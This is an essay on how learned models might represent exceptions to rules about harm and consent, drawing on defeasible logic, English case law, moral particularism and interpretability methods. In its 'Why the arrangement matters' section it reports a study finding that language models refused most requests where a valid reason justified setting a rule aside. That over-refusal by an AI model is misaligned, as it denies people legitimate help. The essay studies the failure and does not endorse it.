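# How learned models represent exceptions to value-laden rules and concepts

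## What it means for a rule about harm or consent to have exceptions

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs fit the data, so programmers don't write the resulting rules. Language models, the best-known networks today, learn from very large collections of text and can then answer questions and give advice. From that text they also learn rules and concepts that carry a value judgement, such as harm, theft and consent. Nearly all of these have exceptions, and most of the exceptions have reasons. Researchers don't yet know how a network represents such an exception. It may store a general rule against harm and a separate exception for surgery, or it may learn a concept of harm that excludes surgery. Few experiments have tested this directly, and much of the relevant evidence comes from studies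 designed for other purposes.

Cutting someone is wrong unless they consented, and that exception has its own exception when the consent was coerced. A mugger who slashes a stranger does wrong, but a surgeon who makes an equally deep incision in a willing patient does not. If the patient agreed only because her husband threatened her, cutting her is wrong.

### Defaults and defeaters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its premises can be true and its conclusion false. "He cut her, so he wronged her" is an example. Similarly, a rule is defeasible if it holds in general but further facts can overturn it. The default is the conclusion a person draws when they know of nothing that counts against it. Adding a premise can remove a conclusion in defeasible reasoning, though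 never in deductive logic. Learning that she consented removes the conclusion that he wronged her, and then learning that her husband had threatened her restores it.

A default is different from a statistical majority. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Canadians are right-handed", which is false as a generalisation although most Canadians are right-handed. Conversely, "birds fly" could stay true even if a freak accident left only flightless birds alive. Similarly, the default against cutting people holds even though most deep scalpel cuts are probably made in operating theatres with the patient's agreement. Since a language model learns from the statistics of text, it is not obvious that it would learn this default as something independent of frequency.

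A defeater is a fact that overturns a default. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater removes the support for the original one. Someone who sees a red-looking wall and then learns that the lamps are red has an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its look is now weak evidence of that. Coercion also undercuts. The husband's threat cancels the support that the patient's "yes" gave to the surgeon, so the default against cutting her returns. Epistemologists call a fact that defeats a defeater a "defeater-defeater" (see the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*). The news that the patient will die without the operation would instead be a rebutting defeater, because it is a strong reason to cut her but the pain and injury still count against it as much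 as before.

Consent is harder to classify because its role depends on why cutting people is wrong. If it is wrong because it goes against their will, consent removes the reason for the default rule against it. If it is wrong because it injures them, the injury remains even when they agree, so consent can only be a competing reason to weigh against the injury.

In English law, consent is a defence to minor assault, but it is a defence to actual bodily harm only if the act belongs to a recognised category, such as surgery, organised sport, tattooing or ritual circumcision. In *R v BM* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied this rule to a Wolverhampton tattooist who had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple and split a third customer's tongue. The prosecution accepted that all three had consented, but the court held that this was no defence. It quoted an earlier judge, Lord Mustill,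 who thought that consent was essential to a surgeon's immunity but could not be the whole explanation, because operations go far beyond anything that consent alone would excuse. By this standard, a person or network that has learned only "consent makes it all right" has learned the wrong exception, even though it judges every ordinary operation correctly.

### Reasons, oddities and blurred edges

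Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, distinguish exceptions from counter-examples and errors. When a case doesn't fit a generalisation, the generalisation may be false, which makes the case a counter-example, or somebody may have recorded the case wrongly, which makes it an error. With an exception, the generalisation and the record of the case are both correct. For example, people accept the rule against cutting people even though they know that surgeons do it.

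Some exceptions are principled, meaning that the reason for them also applies to new cases. Pekka Väyrynen (2009) argues in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* that a moral principle can include an account of what would make an exception to it permissible, and that a person can grasp the principle without knowing any particular list of exceptions. Consent fits this description fairly well. NHS 111 Wales' *Consent to treatment* defines valid consent as voluntary and informed, given by a person with the capacity to decide. Someone who understands why a threat invalidates consent will see without further teaching that a lie can invalidate it too.

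The trial that led to the Court of Appeal's decision in *Alazawi v Rex* (2026) depended partly on that step. The defendant circumcised boys for religious reasons at their parents' request, which English law allows people without medical training to do. The prosecution argued that he had lied about being a doctor, that the lie invalidated the parents' consent, and that each circumcision was therefore an unlawful wounding. The layers are the same as in the running example, with fraud in place of coercion.

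A learner can only memorise an arbitrary exception, because it has no reason that carries over to other cases. Knowing that the past tense of "go" is "went" doesn't help with the past tense of "glow". Some moral and legal exceptions are partly arbitrary too. In the tattooist's case, the Court of Appeal described the recognised categories as "at best ad hoc". It found two features behind almost all of them, some benefit to society and a sense that it would be unreasonable to punish the act, but no general test. Boxing stayed on the list even though a judge who had looked for a satisfying explanation of its immunity concluded that none was possible, so anyone who learns this body of law has to memorise part of it.

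In a borderline case, it is unclear whether a concept applies. Sacco and colleagues attribute such cases to vagueness, meaning that nobody has fixed the concept's borders. "Coerced" is vague in this way. According to NHS Scotland's *Ensure consent is given voluntarily*, coercion invalidates consent, but pressure can also come from a partner, a relative or a health professional, and even too little time to decide may count as pressure. A patient whose family urged her for weeks to have an operation is therefore a borderline case of coercion. Surgery on a willing patient with appendicitis, by contrast, is a clear case. The surgeon cuts her and does nothing wrong, and a sharper definition of cutting or of harm would not change that verdict.

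The circumcision trial contained both patterns. Under what the lawyers called route one, the jury had to decide whether the man had deceived the parents and whether they had relied on the deception. If both were true, the consent was void, however well he had done the circumcision. Route two was a matter of degree. The judge told the jury that creating slightly more risk than a surgeon would was not a crime, but creating a significant and unnecessary risk was. He asked them to consider together the hygiene, the anaesthetic, the assistants, the questions put to the parents and the standard of the cutting.

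### Looking inside a network

To find out which pattern a network follows, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for a given input. A language model computes one list at each layer for each word or piece of a word, often thousands of numbers long. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. Researchers can look for a direction by averaging the activations for sentences about willing patients and for sentences about unwilling ones, then subtracting one average from the other. To measure how strongly a new sentence has the property, they multiply its activation by the direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the idea that concepts correspond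 to directions as a useful approximation that fails in some settings.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They might train it on the activations for a thousand sentences about cutting, each labeled "consented" or "did not consent", and then test it on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about consent. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show the network uses that information to produce its output. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene, for example by shifting the activations along the direction the probe learned and checking whether the output changes.

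A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the nonzero entries. This can be written as h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, D is a learned dictionary of directions, and z is the list, which records how much of each direction is present. Training balances accurate rebuilding against a penalty that keeps most of z at zero. A feature is one entry of the dictionary, active on inputs that share a recognisable property, such as mentions of surgery or of threats.

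People choose a feature's name by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and the name can mislead, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests. Feature absorption is a bigger problem for exceptions than misleading names. It occurs when a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one already includes its direction. If a feature for surgical incisions absorbed a feature for injuries, an observer could conclude that the network does not represent surgery as injury, even though the incision feature also represents the injury.

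### Three possible arrangements

With these terms the question becomes a choice among three internal arrangements.

In a graded boundary, the network adds all considerations into one score for wrongness, and an exception is a case that scores below the cut-off. A deep cut raises the score, the patient's consent and the operating theatre lower it, and the husband's threat raises it again. Route two in the circumcision trial had roughly this form. The willing patient's operation scores low and differs from a borderline case only in its distance from the cut-off, so the network doesn't need to represent a wrong that consent has removed.

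In an override, the general concept stays represented and a separate signal blocks its effect. Programmers have long written exceptions this way by hand. *LOGicalThought* (2025) gives the example of a rule that birds eat worms, a second rule that penguins do not, and an explicit declaration that the second overrides the first. Training could produce something equivalent in a network without an explicit declaration. The network would then represent the surgeon's incision as an injury, just as it does the mugger's, but a signal for consent would keep the injury from affecting the verdict, and a signal for coercion would switch off the consent signal.

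In a case memory, the network stores exceptional cases one by one, much as a child memorizes "went" as the past tense of "go". Appendix operations, tattoos, pierced ears and boxing matches each have their own entry with a verdict, and so does the patient whose husband threatened her. The network's verdict on a new case depends on which entries the case most resembles.

All three arrangements can give the right verdict on the mugger, the surgeon and the coerced patient, even the graded boundary if its weights are suitable. Correct answers on familiar cases are therefore weak evidence of which arrangement a network uses. A real network could also mix arrangements, for example by using an override for consent and a case memory for boxing. The arrangements should behave differently when a network is given a kind of exception that was missing from its training, or a case with some of the facts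 left out.

Emergency surgery can serve as an example of the new kind of exception. LSU Law's *Defining Consent* quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1914 that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency where the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait. Suppose a network's training data includes many examples of willing patients but none of unconscious ones.

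With a graded boundary, the network adds up the features of a case, and its verdict depends on the total. A doctor, an ambulance and a life at stake all lower the score, so the network may well approve of the operation without representing the reason for the exception. The same method would favour the Wolverhampton tattooist. He had a consent form for removing the ear, he promised sterile conditions, and a plastic surgeon conceded that the skin edge was cleanly cut. Each detail makes the case look more like surgery, but the court called his precautions immaterial. We should therefore expect a graded boundary to exempt any case that resembles past exceptions in enough small ways.

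When an exception works as an override, its reach depends on what activates the blocking signal. If only a spoken or written "yes" activates it, the model treats a surgeon operating on an unconscious patient the same way as a mugger. If the signal responds to something broader, such as whether the patient would accept the operation, the exception immediately covers the surgeon too. It may well extend to other rules, because the same signal could block the judgment that taking a neighbour's ladder or entering her house is wrong.

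A case memory extends an exception only to cases that resemble the stored ones. Emergency surgery closely resembles ordinary surgery, so the network would probably get it right. It would do worse with a bystander who opens a choking man's windpipe with a penknife, because a knife at a throat in the street looks far more like a stored attack than a stored operation. English judges extend their own list of exceptions in a similar way. The court in the tattooist's case did not want judges to create new exceptions except, perhaps, by "close analogy" with an existing one.

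The arrangements also differ in how they handle missing information. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that judges must often rule on incomplete facts, and a language model must do the same when it reads a two-line question. Take the sentence "A man cut open a woman's arm", which doesn't mention consent. Under an override, no signal blocks the default, so it applies at full strength. Learning that she consented should reverse the verdict, and learning that she did so under threat should restore it. Under a graded boundary, the silence about consent may add nothing to the score, so the verdict would depend on the other details, and changing "cut open" to "made an incision in" could move it. The score may also land in the middle, where it looks the same as the score for a woman who half agreed. Under a case memory, the verdict follows the nearest stored case, so a small change of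 wording can switch it from an assault to an operation. These are tendencies, and they don't prove which arrangement a model uses. A graded boundary could, for instance, learn to count silence about consent heavily against the man, and it would then behave like a default.

### Why the arrangement matters

A model can extend an exception correctly, too far, or not at all, and tests on the original case seldom show which. *DeFAb* (2026) is a dataset of tasks in which a solver must revise a set of rules to fit an observation that conflicts with them. Simple repair methods solved all 336 tasks in one panel because an exception for a single individual was enough, so the result doesn't show how widely a solver would apply an exception. When the researchers inserted an over-general exception into 36 tasks, it resolved the conflict every time but broke other, correct predictions in 34 of them. In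 the running example, the narrow exception clears only one surgeon, while the over-general one clears anyone who holds a signed form, including the man who obtained it with a threat.

In practice, a model that fails to extend an exception refuses the request. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of language models with requests for help getting around rules that no longer deserved obedience, because the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or unfairly applied, or the user had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, though in 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason that defeated the rule. The paper distinguishes overriding a rule for a specific reason (a defeater) from making a continuous judgement that context can shift. Its figures suggest that a model can recognise a defeater without acting on it. This would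 happen if the signal that should block the rule never reached the decision. It would also happen if the model made a graded judgement and gave the reason too little weight, a fault that would need a different repair.

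## Philosophical accounts of where exceptions belong

Since the 1940s, philosophers and lawyers have argued about whether an exception is part of a concept or lies outside it and limits its effect, and about whether a rule's exceptions can be listed in advance. Hart started the debate when he borrowed the word "defeasible" from property law. According to Pollock, epistemologists took the word from Hart, and artificial intelligence researchers rediscovered the idea around 1980 without knowing the philosophical work. Pollock, who knew nothing of AI, had developed his own formal theory in 1979 but didn't publish it until 1986 because he assumed nobody would be interested.

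### Deriving the verdict step by step

*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) proposes a logic for drawing conclusions from incomplete knowledge. Ordinary logic has no good way to express "birds fly". "All birds fly" is false, and "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on" needs a complete list of exceptions. The reasoner must also establish that a particular bird is not one of those exceptions before concluding that it flies.

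Reiter therefore added a new kind of rule, the default rule, which has the form "prerequisite : justification / conclusion". The reasoner must already accept the prerequisite, but the justification only has to be consistent with what the reasoner accepts. The rule for birds is "bird : flies / flies". A reasoner who accepts that something is a bird concludes that it flies, unless something else they accept rules that out.

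Three default rules cover the running example:

- Rule 1. Cut : wronged and no valid consent / wronged
- Rule 2. Said yes : valid consent and no threat / valid consent
- Rule 3. Valid consent : not wronged / not wronged

Our conclusion can change as we learn more facts, even though the rules stay the same. At first we know only that he cut her. The prerequisite of rule 1 holds, and nothing conflicts with the assumption that she gave no valid consent, so we conclude that he wronged her. Then we learn that she said yes. Nothing suggests a threat, so by rule 2 we accept that her consent was valid. This contradicts part of rule 1's justification, so rule 1 no longer applies, and by rule 3 he did not wrong her. Finally we learn of the husband's threat. It contradicts rule 2's justification, so we can no longer conclude that her consent was valid. Rule 3 loses its prerequisite, rule 1 applies again,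 and we conclude that he wronged her.

Reiter's definition of an extension, a set of beliefs that a reasoner can settle on, keeps the order of the steps from changing the conclusion here. Without it, someone who knows that she said yes could try rule 1 first, find nothing against it yet, and conclude that he wronged her. *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* gives the definition as a test. To test a candidate set S, one builds the smallest set that contains the known facts, everything that follows logically from its own members, and the conclusion of every default rule whose prerequisite is in the new set and whose justification doesn't conflict with S. S is an extension only if the new set is identical to S. The candidate "cut, said yes, wronged" fails because nothing in it conflicts with the justification of rule 2, so the new set also contains "valid consent", which the candidate lacks.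 With these facts, only the set in which her consent is valid and he did not wrong her passes the test.

That result depends on the wording of rule 1, which already mentions consent. If we had instead written two simpler rules, "cut : wronged / wronged" and "said yes : not wronged / not wronged", applying either would block the other. There would then be two extensions, one in which the surgeon wronged her and one in which he didn't. Logicians call this pattern the Nixon diamond, because Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. A cautious reasoner, who accepts only what all the extensions share, couldn't conclude either that the surgeon wronged her or that he didn't.

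Pollock reached a similar result with diagrams in which arguments attack one another. Two arguments with opposite conclusions rebut each other, while an undercutting attack runs only one way. If one reliable person tells you that it is raining and another tells you that it isn't, you should believe neither, which Pollock calls collective defeat. If consent only rebutted the default against cutting people, and was equally strong, we would have no opinion about ordinary surgery. We do have one, so consent must either be stronger than the default or work in some other way.

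His account of reinstatement is easier to apply. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all of them are. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This restores the first conclusion, although Simon has offered no evidence about swans. To work this out, we start with Simon's argument, which nothing attacks, and move backwards. In the running example, nothing attacks the argument from the husband's threat. That argument defeats the step from her "yes" to valid consent, so nothing defeats the step from the cut to the wrong.

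*Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2007) treats reasons as default rules ranked by priority. A rule is active when its prerequisite holds, and it is defeated if a higher-ranked active rule has the opposite conclusion. For example, when a surgeon cuts a consenting patient, one rule concludes from the cut that the patient was wronged, and another concludes from the consent that the patient was not. If the consent rule ranks higher, the surgeon did not wrong the patient.

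We can represent the threat in this system in two ways. We could add a third rule at the top of the ranking, "cut, said yes and threatened, so wronged". On Horty's basic definition, the consent rule still defeats the original rule against cutting, and the verdict comes entirely from the new rule. Or we could add a rule of exclusion, "threatened, so disregard the consent rule". With the consent rule excluded, the verdict comes from the original rule.

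Both versions give the right answer in all three stages of the example, but the rule of exclusion can cover more cases. The top-ranked rule is specific to cutting, so someone would have to write separate rules for lending a car and letting a stranger into the house. The rule of exclusion refers only to consent and threats, so with a general rule about consent, it covers both of those cases without further additions.

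Horty also lets default reasoning determine the ranking itself. This matters in law, where people often agree about the facts but disagree about what takes priority. The argument in the Wolverhampton tattooist's case, for instance, was over whether the customers' consent outranked the rule against injury.

### The word "unless"

In *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949), Hart asked what a student must learn to understand the legal concept of a contract. The student must learn the conditions for a contract, such as at least two parties, an offer and an acceptance. But a contract can meet all of these conditions and still fail if one party lied, made threats or was insane. Hart thought that the student must also learn the exceptions that can follow the word "unless", and that no definition by necessary and sufficient conditions could replace this knowledge.

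Hart thought that "true, full and free" consent, which legal theorists used to say a contract requires, was only a summary of the defences. Consent is free if nobody used threats and true if nobody lied. The theorists had written as though a court had to find a state of mind with those three qualities. Hart treated the word "voluntary" in much the same way, as a word that excludes a mixed collection of excuses and does not name a mental element that every excuse removes.

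If Hart is right, nobody could first learn what free consent is and then work out which facts defeat it. This is hard to accept as it stands, because people who know that threats defeat consent can usually work out that lies do too, and a list of defences alone gives them no way to do so. Threats and lies seem to undermine the same thing, perhaps a person's control over what happens to her. Hart could answer that "control" is just another summary of the same list, but this would be more convincing if people had to learn each new defence separately.

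Philosophers attacked the essay's second claim harder. Hart said that sentences such as "he hit her" primarily ascribe responsibility for an event, much as a verdict does, rather than describe it. Peter Geach replied in 1960 that such sentences also occur where nobody is ascribing responsibility. Someone who says "if he hit her, he should apologise" has not blamed him. That sentence and "he hit her" together imply that he should apologise. The inference is valid only if "he hit her" means the same in both places, so its meaning can't consist in the act of blaming.

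Hart accepted Geach's criticism and disowned the essay. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, argues that Hart was wrong to disown it for that reason. Geach had assumed that anyone who utters an indicative sentence by itself is asserting its content, which Hart and his Oxford colleagues denied.

The outcome of that dispute does not affect the point about "unless". Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, complains that people use the troubled history of Hart's essay as an excuse to dismiss defeasibility. Loui finds that the critics considered defeasibility the most agreeable part of the essay.

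### Consent as an element and as a defence

A sceptic can accept everything Hart said about contracts and still deny that it matters. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer long held that most exceptions can be written into the rule itself. In a review of Duarte d'Almeida's book *Allowing for Exceptions*, he gives the example of a speed limit with an exception for emergencies. A legislator could write instead that people who are not driving to the hospital while pregnant or ill must not exceed 60 miles per hour. The exception is then part of the description of who must obey. In Schauer's other example, "no sexual relations except with your spouse" and "no fornication" forbid the same thing, and English just happens to have a single word for it. Similarly, everyday English has the word "stealing", which already excludes taking things with the owner's agreement, but no common word for cutting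 a person without her agreement.

Duarte d'Almeida (2013), in *A Proof-Based Account of Legal Exceptions*, argues that the sceptic leaves out uncertainty. A court doesn't know everything that happened, so it has to decide on what it can establish. Failing to establish that someone consented is different from establishing that they didn't. On this account, a fact is an exception to a type of decision if establishing the fact is enough to make the decision incorrect, and if a court can correctly make the decision without establishing that the fact is absent.

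One legal system might define a crime as cutting a person without consent, which makes the absence of consent an element of the offence. Another might define the crime as cutting a person and treat consent as a defence. Proof that a man cut a woman would then establish every element of the offence in the second system, but not in the first.

| What the court establishes about consent | Absence of consent is an element | Consent is a defence |
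|---|---|---|
| She consented | Acquit | Acquit |
| She did not consent | Convict | Convict |
| Neither | Acquit | Convict |

The two legal systems reach different results only when the court doesn't know whether the woman consented. The first part of the definition holds in both systems, since proof of consent always rules out a conviction. The second part holds only where consent is a defence, because there the court can convict without knowing whether she consented. By this test, consent is an exception in the second system, while its absence is part of the offence in the first. Someone like Schauer, who thinks exceptions can be rewritten as part of the rule, would still call the two laws equivalent.

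A court may know that the patient said yes but not whether her husband threatened her. If coercion is an exception to the force of her "yes", her consent stands until someone establishes the threat, and the surgeon goes free. If the law instead requires proof that she agreed freely, her "yes" is not enough, and a court in the second system convicts the surgeon.

Courts can allocate the burden of proof in more than two ways. Schauer points out that a defendant who claims self-defence may have to prove it, or may only have to raise the possibility, after which the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Duarte d'Almeida's account can accommodate this because it lets the standard of proof vary. If a reasonable possibility of consent is enough, the defendant is convicted when there is no evidence of consent but acquitted when there is weak evidence of it.

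The account is also meant to apply outside courtrooms. According to a review by Kotsoglou (2017), *Allowing For Exceptions* claims that people can fairly accuse someone without first ruling out every excuse. Kotsoglou objects that much of this is old, because Reiter's logic, which the book doesn't discuss, already describes how to draw a conclusion when there is no information to the contrary.

The objection is a good one, because both legal systems translate directly into default rules. When the absence of consent is an element, it belongs in the prerequisite, as in "cut and no consent : wronged / wronged". When consent is a defence, its absence belongs in the justification, as in "cut : wronged and no consent / wronged". A court must establish the prerequisite, but the justification only has to be consistent with what the court has established. Duarte d'Almeida's distinction is therefore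 the one between a default rule's prerequisite and its justification. The book does add an argument that lawyers have always meant this by an exception.

Leaving out facts does not always reveal where a person, or a language model, has put an exception. Suppose someone defines the wrong as cutting without consent, so that the absence of consent is an element, and also assumes that people normally don't agree to have their arms cut open. When they hear only that a man cut open a woman's arm, they will presume that she didn't consent and conclude that he wronged her. Their answers match the right-hand column of the table, even though the exception is still inside their concept.

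A change of setting might distinguish someone who presumes that consent is absent from someone who treats consent as a defence. Patients in a hospital normally do consent, so the first person would reverse the presumption and drop the conclusion before anyone had established consent. The second should keep the conclusion until there is evidence of consent. Even this test is weak if the second person counts the hospital setting itself as sufficient evidence.

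### What remains when a reason loses

W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that a promise creates a prima facie duty, meaning a feature that would settle what to do if nothing else of moral importance were present. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and on the way comes across an accident whose victims need help. They should stop and help, but Ross denied that this is an exception to a duty to keep promises, because the prima facie duty remains. The person who stops should feel some compunction about breaking the promise and owes some attempt to make it up to the friend.

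Ross's list of prima facie duties included keeping promises, repairing past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. He gave no general ranking and thought that people have to use their judgement in particular cases. On this view, exceptions appear only in rules about what to do all things considered, and a principle such as "the fact that you promised to do something counts in favour of doing it" has none.

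A patient's consent to surgery seems to remove one reason against cutting her, which is that it would be against her will. The surgeon owes her no apology for having cut her. But the injury still counts against the act and limits how he may do it, so he must use an anaesthetic and must not make the incision longer than the operation needs. The expected benefit of the operation outweighs this remaining reason. This account fits Lord Mustill's view of the surgeon's immunity.

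Schauer gives a comparable pair of cases. Someone who runs down a road at 25 miles per hour doesn't break a 20-mile-per-hour limit, because the limit applies only to vehicles. Someone who drives at 40 to get a badly wounded passenger to hospital is subject to the limit, but a more important consideration overrides it. The surgeon resembles the runner with respect to the patient's will and the driver with respect to her injury. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether the exception for surgery is inside or outside the concept of harm, since the answer can differ for each reason behind the rule.

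### Whether anyone can list the exceptions

The derivations so far all used a short list of facts that defeat consent. If the real list has no end, nobody can complete Schauer's rewriting. Sacco and colleagues illustrate the resulting dilemma with the sentence "carnivores eat meat". If we turn it into a universal statement by listing the exceptions, we will almost certainly miss one, which makes the statement false. If we instead write "carnivores eat meat except those that don't", the statement is true but tells us almost nothing.

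In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to expect omissions, which he called open texture. A word can be precise for every case that has come up and still leave us unsure whether it applies to a strange new one. Waismann's example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size, since nobody has decided in advance whether it would still be a cat. Vagueness is different because it affects cases that already exist.

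Hart took up the idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961), holding that a rule with an "unless" clause is still a rule even when nobody can complete the clause in advance. As Schauer recounts, Richard Posner and Richard Tur went further and claimed that law by its nature always allows judges to add new exceptions. Schauer disagrees and thinks that some legal systems allow this at some times and others don't. The tattooist's case supports Schauer's view, since the court considered itself largely unable to add to its list. A system could in principle refuse all additions and accept the bad results.

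Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, tries to show how a rule can bind people although nobody can list all its exceptions. The title refers to a legal maxim. If a notice reads "free parking on Sundays", a driver can infer that parking costs money on other days. Holton had first worked out the idea for morality, where he added the premise "that's it" to moral arguments. The premise means that no further fact about the case, together with some further principle, takes over from the principle in use. For example, someone might argue, "He cut her. Any act of cutting someone is wrong, if that's it. That's it. Therefore he did wrong." If we learn that she consented, the argument remains valid, but its last premise is false, because a principle about cutting with consent takes over. If we then learn that she consented under threat, the argument that he did nothing wrong because she consented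 fails in the same way.

Holton thus keeps ordinary deductive logic and puts all the uncertainty into one premise, which nobody can be sure of without some grasp of which further principles exist. *Exceptions and Supersession* argues that Holton's attempt to combine universal rules with exceptions is unsatisfactory. *The Whole Truth About the Law* is more favourable, though it too proposes refinements. It applies the theory to disputes in which lawyers disagree over whether an exception exists at all, which the usual AI models of legal argument leave out. Such disputes are common on appeal, where the facts are often no longer at issue.

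Väyrynen's hedged principles, which refer to the reason behind a rule instead of listing exceptions, answer Sacco's dilemma more directly. For example, a hedged principle might be that cutting a person is wrong because it takes away her control over her own body, but permissible where that reason doesn't apply and nothing else counts against it. The exception clause isn't empty, because we can ask of a new case whether the person had control over what happened to her. For the unconscious patient, we have to ask what she would have chosen, and that question has an answer.

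This works better in areas that have a reason of that kind. Consent mostly does, but the English list of permitted injuries has no single reason behind it, so a hedged principle would either get parts of the list wrong or need several unrelated reasons.

### Particularism

Jonathan Dancy rejects the search for moral principles altogether. In *Ethics without Principles* (2004), he defends particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of them. He supports it mainly with holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration in favour of something in one case can be irrelevant, or count against it, in another.

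One of Dancy's examples is about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But suppose I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Then the fact that something looks red is a reason to think it is blue. Ross's theory doesn't allow such reversals, since he holds that having promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it.

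The drug example also can't be modelled as a simple sum of considerations. Suppose a score for "it is red" starts at b, gains r if the thing looks red, and gains d if I have taken the drug. A total above zero means "red" and a total below zero means "not red". Without the drug, a thing that looks red is red, so b + r > 0. With the drug, a thing that looks blue is red, so b + d > 0. Adding these gives 2b + r + d > 0. But a thing that looks blue without the drug is not red, so b < 0, and a thing that looks red with the drug is not red, so b + r + d < 0. Adding these gives 2b + r + d < 0, which contradicts the first result, so no choice of numbers fits all four cases.

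The running example is easier to model with a sum. If the cut adds 1 to a score for wrongness, her "yes" subtracts 2 and the threat adds 2, the total is 1 for the cut alone, −1 with her "yes", and 1 when the "yes" is given under threat. These totals match all three verdicts. A sum works here because the threat cancels the force of the "yes" without reversing it.

Dancy's term "enabler" is useful for describing cancellation. An enabler is a condition that allows a reason to count without being a further reason itself. If I have promised to do something, the promise is a reason to do it, and the absence of duress is an enabler. Likewise, the absence of the husband's threat allows the patient's "yes" to count. This is close to Pollock's earlier account, since removing an enabler has the same effect as adding an undercutting defeater.

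Holism alone does not imply particularism. Horty applied his account to Dancy's argument, and the rule of exclusion from the derivation above shows the flaw in that argument. Under that set of rules, the patient's "yes" counts in the surgeon's favor in one case and has no weight in the next, as a holist would expect, yet every rule in the set is general. A particularist must also claim that no finite set of such rules would be enough.

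Particularism also has trouble with ordinary cases. If any consideration can be a reason in a suitable context, then the fact that an act would kill someone seems to have the same standing as the fact that it would involve brown shoelaces. Critics call this flattening the moral landscape. Dancy and others answered that killing, unlike the colour of shoelaces, is a default reason, which counts unless something switches it off. McKeever and Ridge, in *Turning on Default Reasons*, reply that most ways of drawing this distinction are implausible or don't prevent the flattening, and that only very deflationary ones escape this criticism.

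Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, considers the suggestion that a default reason is one that counts in normal circumstances. "Normal" can't mean "usual" here, because cutting people would count against an act by default even in a town where surgeons made every cut. So calling something a default reason doesn't tell us how often it counts, which depends on what happens in the world. Väyrynen concludes that default reasons give no special support to particularism, because people who believe in principles can use them just as well.

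### Learning moral words without a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Children learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, mostly as other people do. Two acts can't differ in whether they are wrong unless they also differ in some way that we could describe without moral words. If wrong acts had nothing in common at this descriptive level, as a thoroughgoing particularist might say, the examples would contain nothing for a learner to pick up. Since people do learn the word, they conclude that wrong acts must share a pattern.

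If we describe each act by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether there was a cut, a "yes" or a threat, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible descriptions and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide them into wrong and not wrong. After a child has learned the verdicts for 100 descriptions, 2⁹²⁴ of these divisions still fit. For any act with a new description, exactly half of the remaining divisions make it wrong, so the child can only guess unless there is some reason to favour certain divisions over others.

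So the learner must favour some divisions, and those must roughly match the ones other people use. This does not show that there are moral principles in the traditional sense, because a pattern may be too complicated for anyone to state. People also recognise faces by a pattern that few could write down.

Dancy replied that someone can be able to apply a concept to new cases without having a rule, and he suggested that neural networks could help to explain how. A particularist can add that the similarities between wrong acts may be visible only to someone who already has moral concerns.

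For example, a husband's threat, a false claim to be a doctor and a rushed signature just before an operation all invalidate consent, though they are physically very different. They form a group for someone who asks whether the woman's decision was really her own. But if people can sort new cases correctly from ordinary descriptions, some function leads from the descriptions to the verdicts, and that function is a pattern in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's sense. Dancy's reply therefore works better against explicit principles than against patterns.

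The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion in a 2006 paper by training small neural networks to classify cases of killing someone or allowing someone to die as morally acceptable or unacceptable. Each case specified the people involved, the act, a motive such as self-defence or revenge, and sometimes a consequence such as saving many innocent lives. A network received each case one piece at a time, and nobody programmed a moral principle into it. After training, its classifications also matched Guarini's judgments on most of the cases it had not seen before.

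Both sides can use this result. The network had no explicit principles, as Dancy predicted, but it could succeed on new cases only because the verdicts had a pattern that its training could find, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would insist. The result is weak evidence about whether morality as a whole has such a pattern, because Guarini chose the vocabulary and, by including motives such as revenge and self-defence, had already picked out much of what matters. A child hears about such motives mixed in with many morally irrelevant details.

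Guarini distinguished classifying a case from reclassifying it, or changing one's mind about it. People often revise a verdict by comparing two cases. Someone who has approved of the coerced patient's operation might compare it with an operation on a patient who refused, and ask whether agreeing under threat differs enough from refusing to justify opposite verdicts. Guarini concluded that a network could do some of the classifying without explicit principles, but that principles best explain the reclassifying.

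## How a network can learn a rule together with its exceptions

Guarini's networks learned from examples to classify killings, without any explicit principle. Researchers had been arguing since the 1980s, with English verbs as their example, about whether one network can learn a general rule and its exceptions at the same time.

### The past-tense debate

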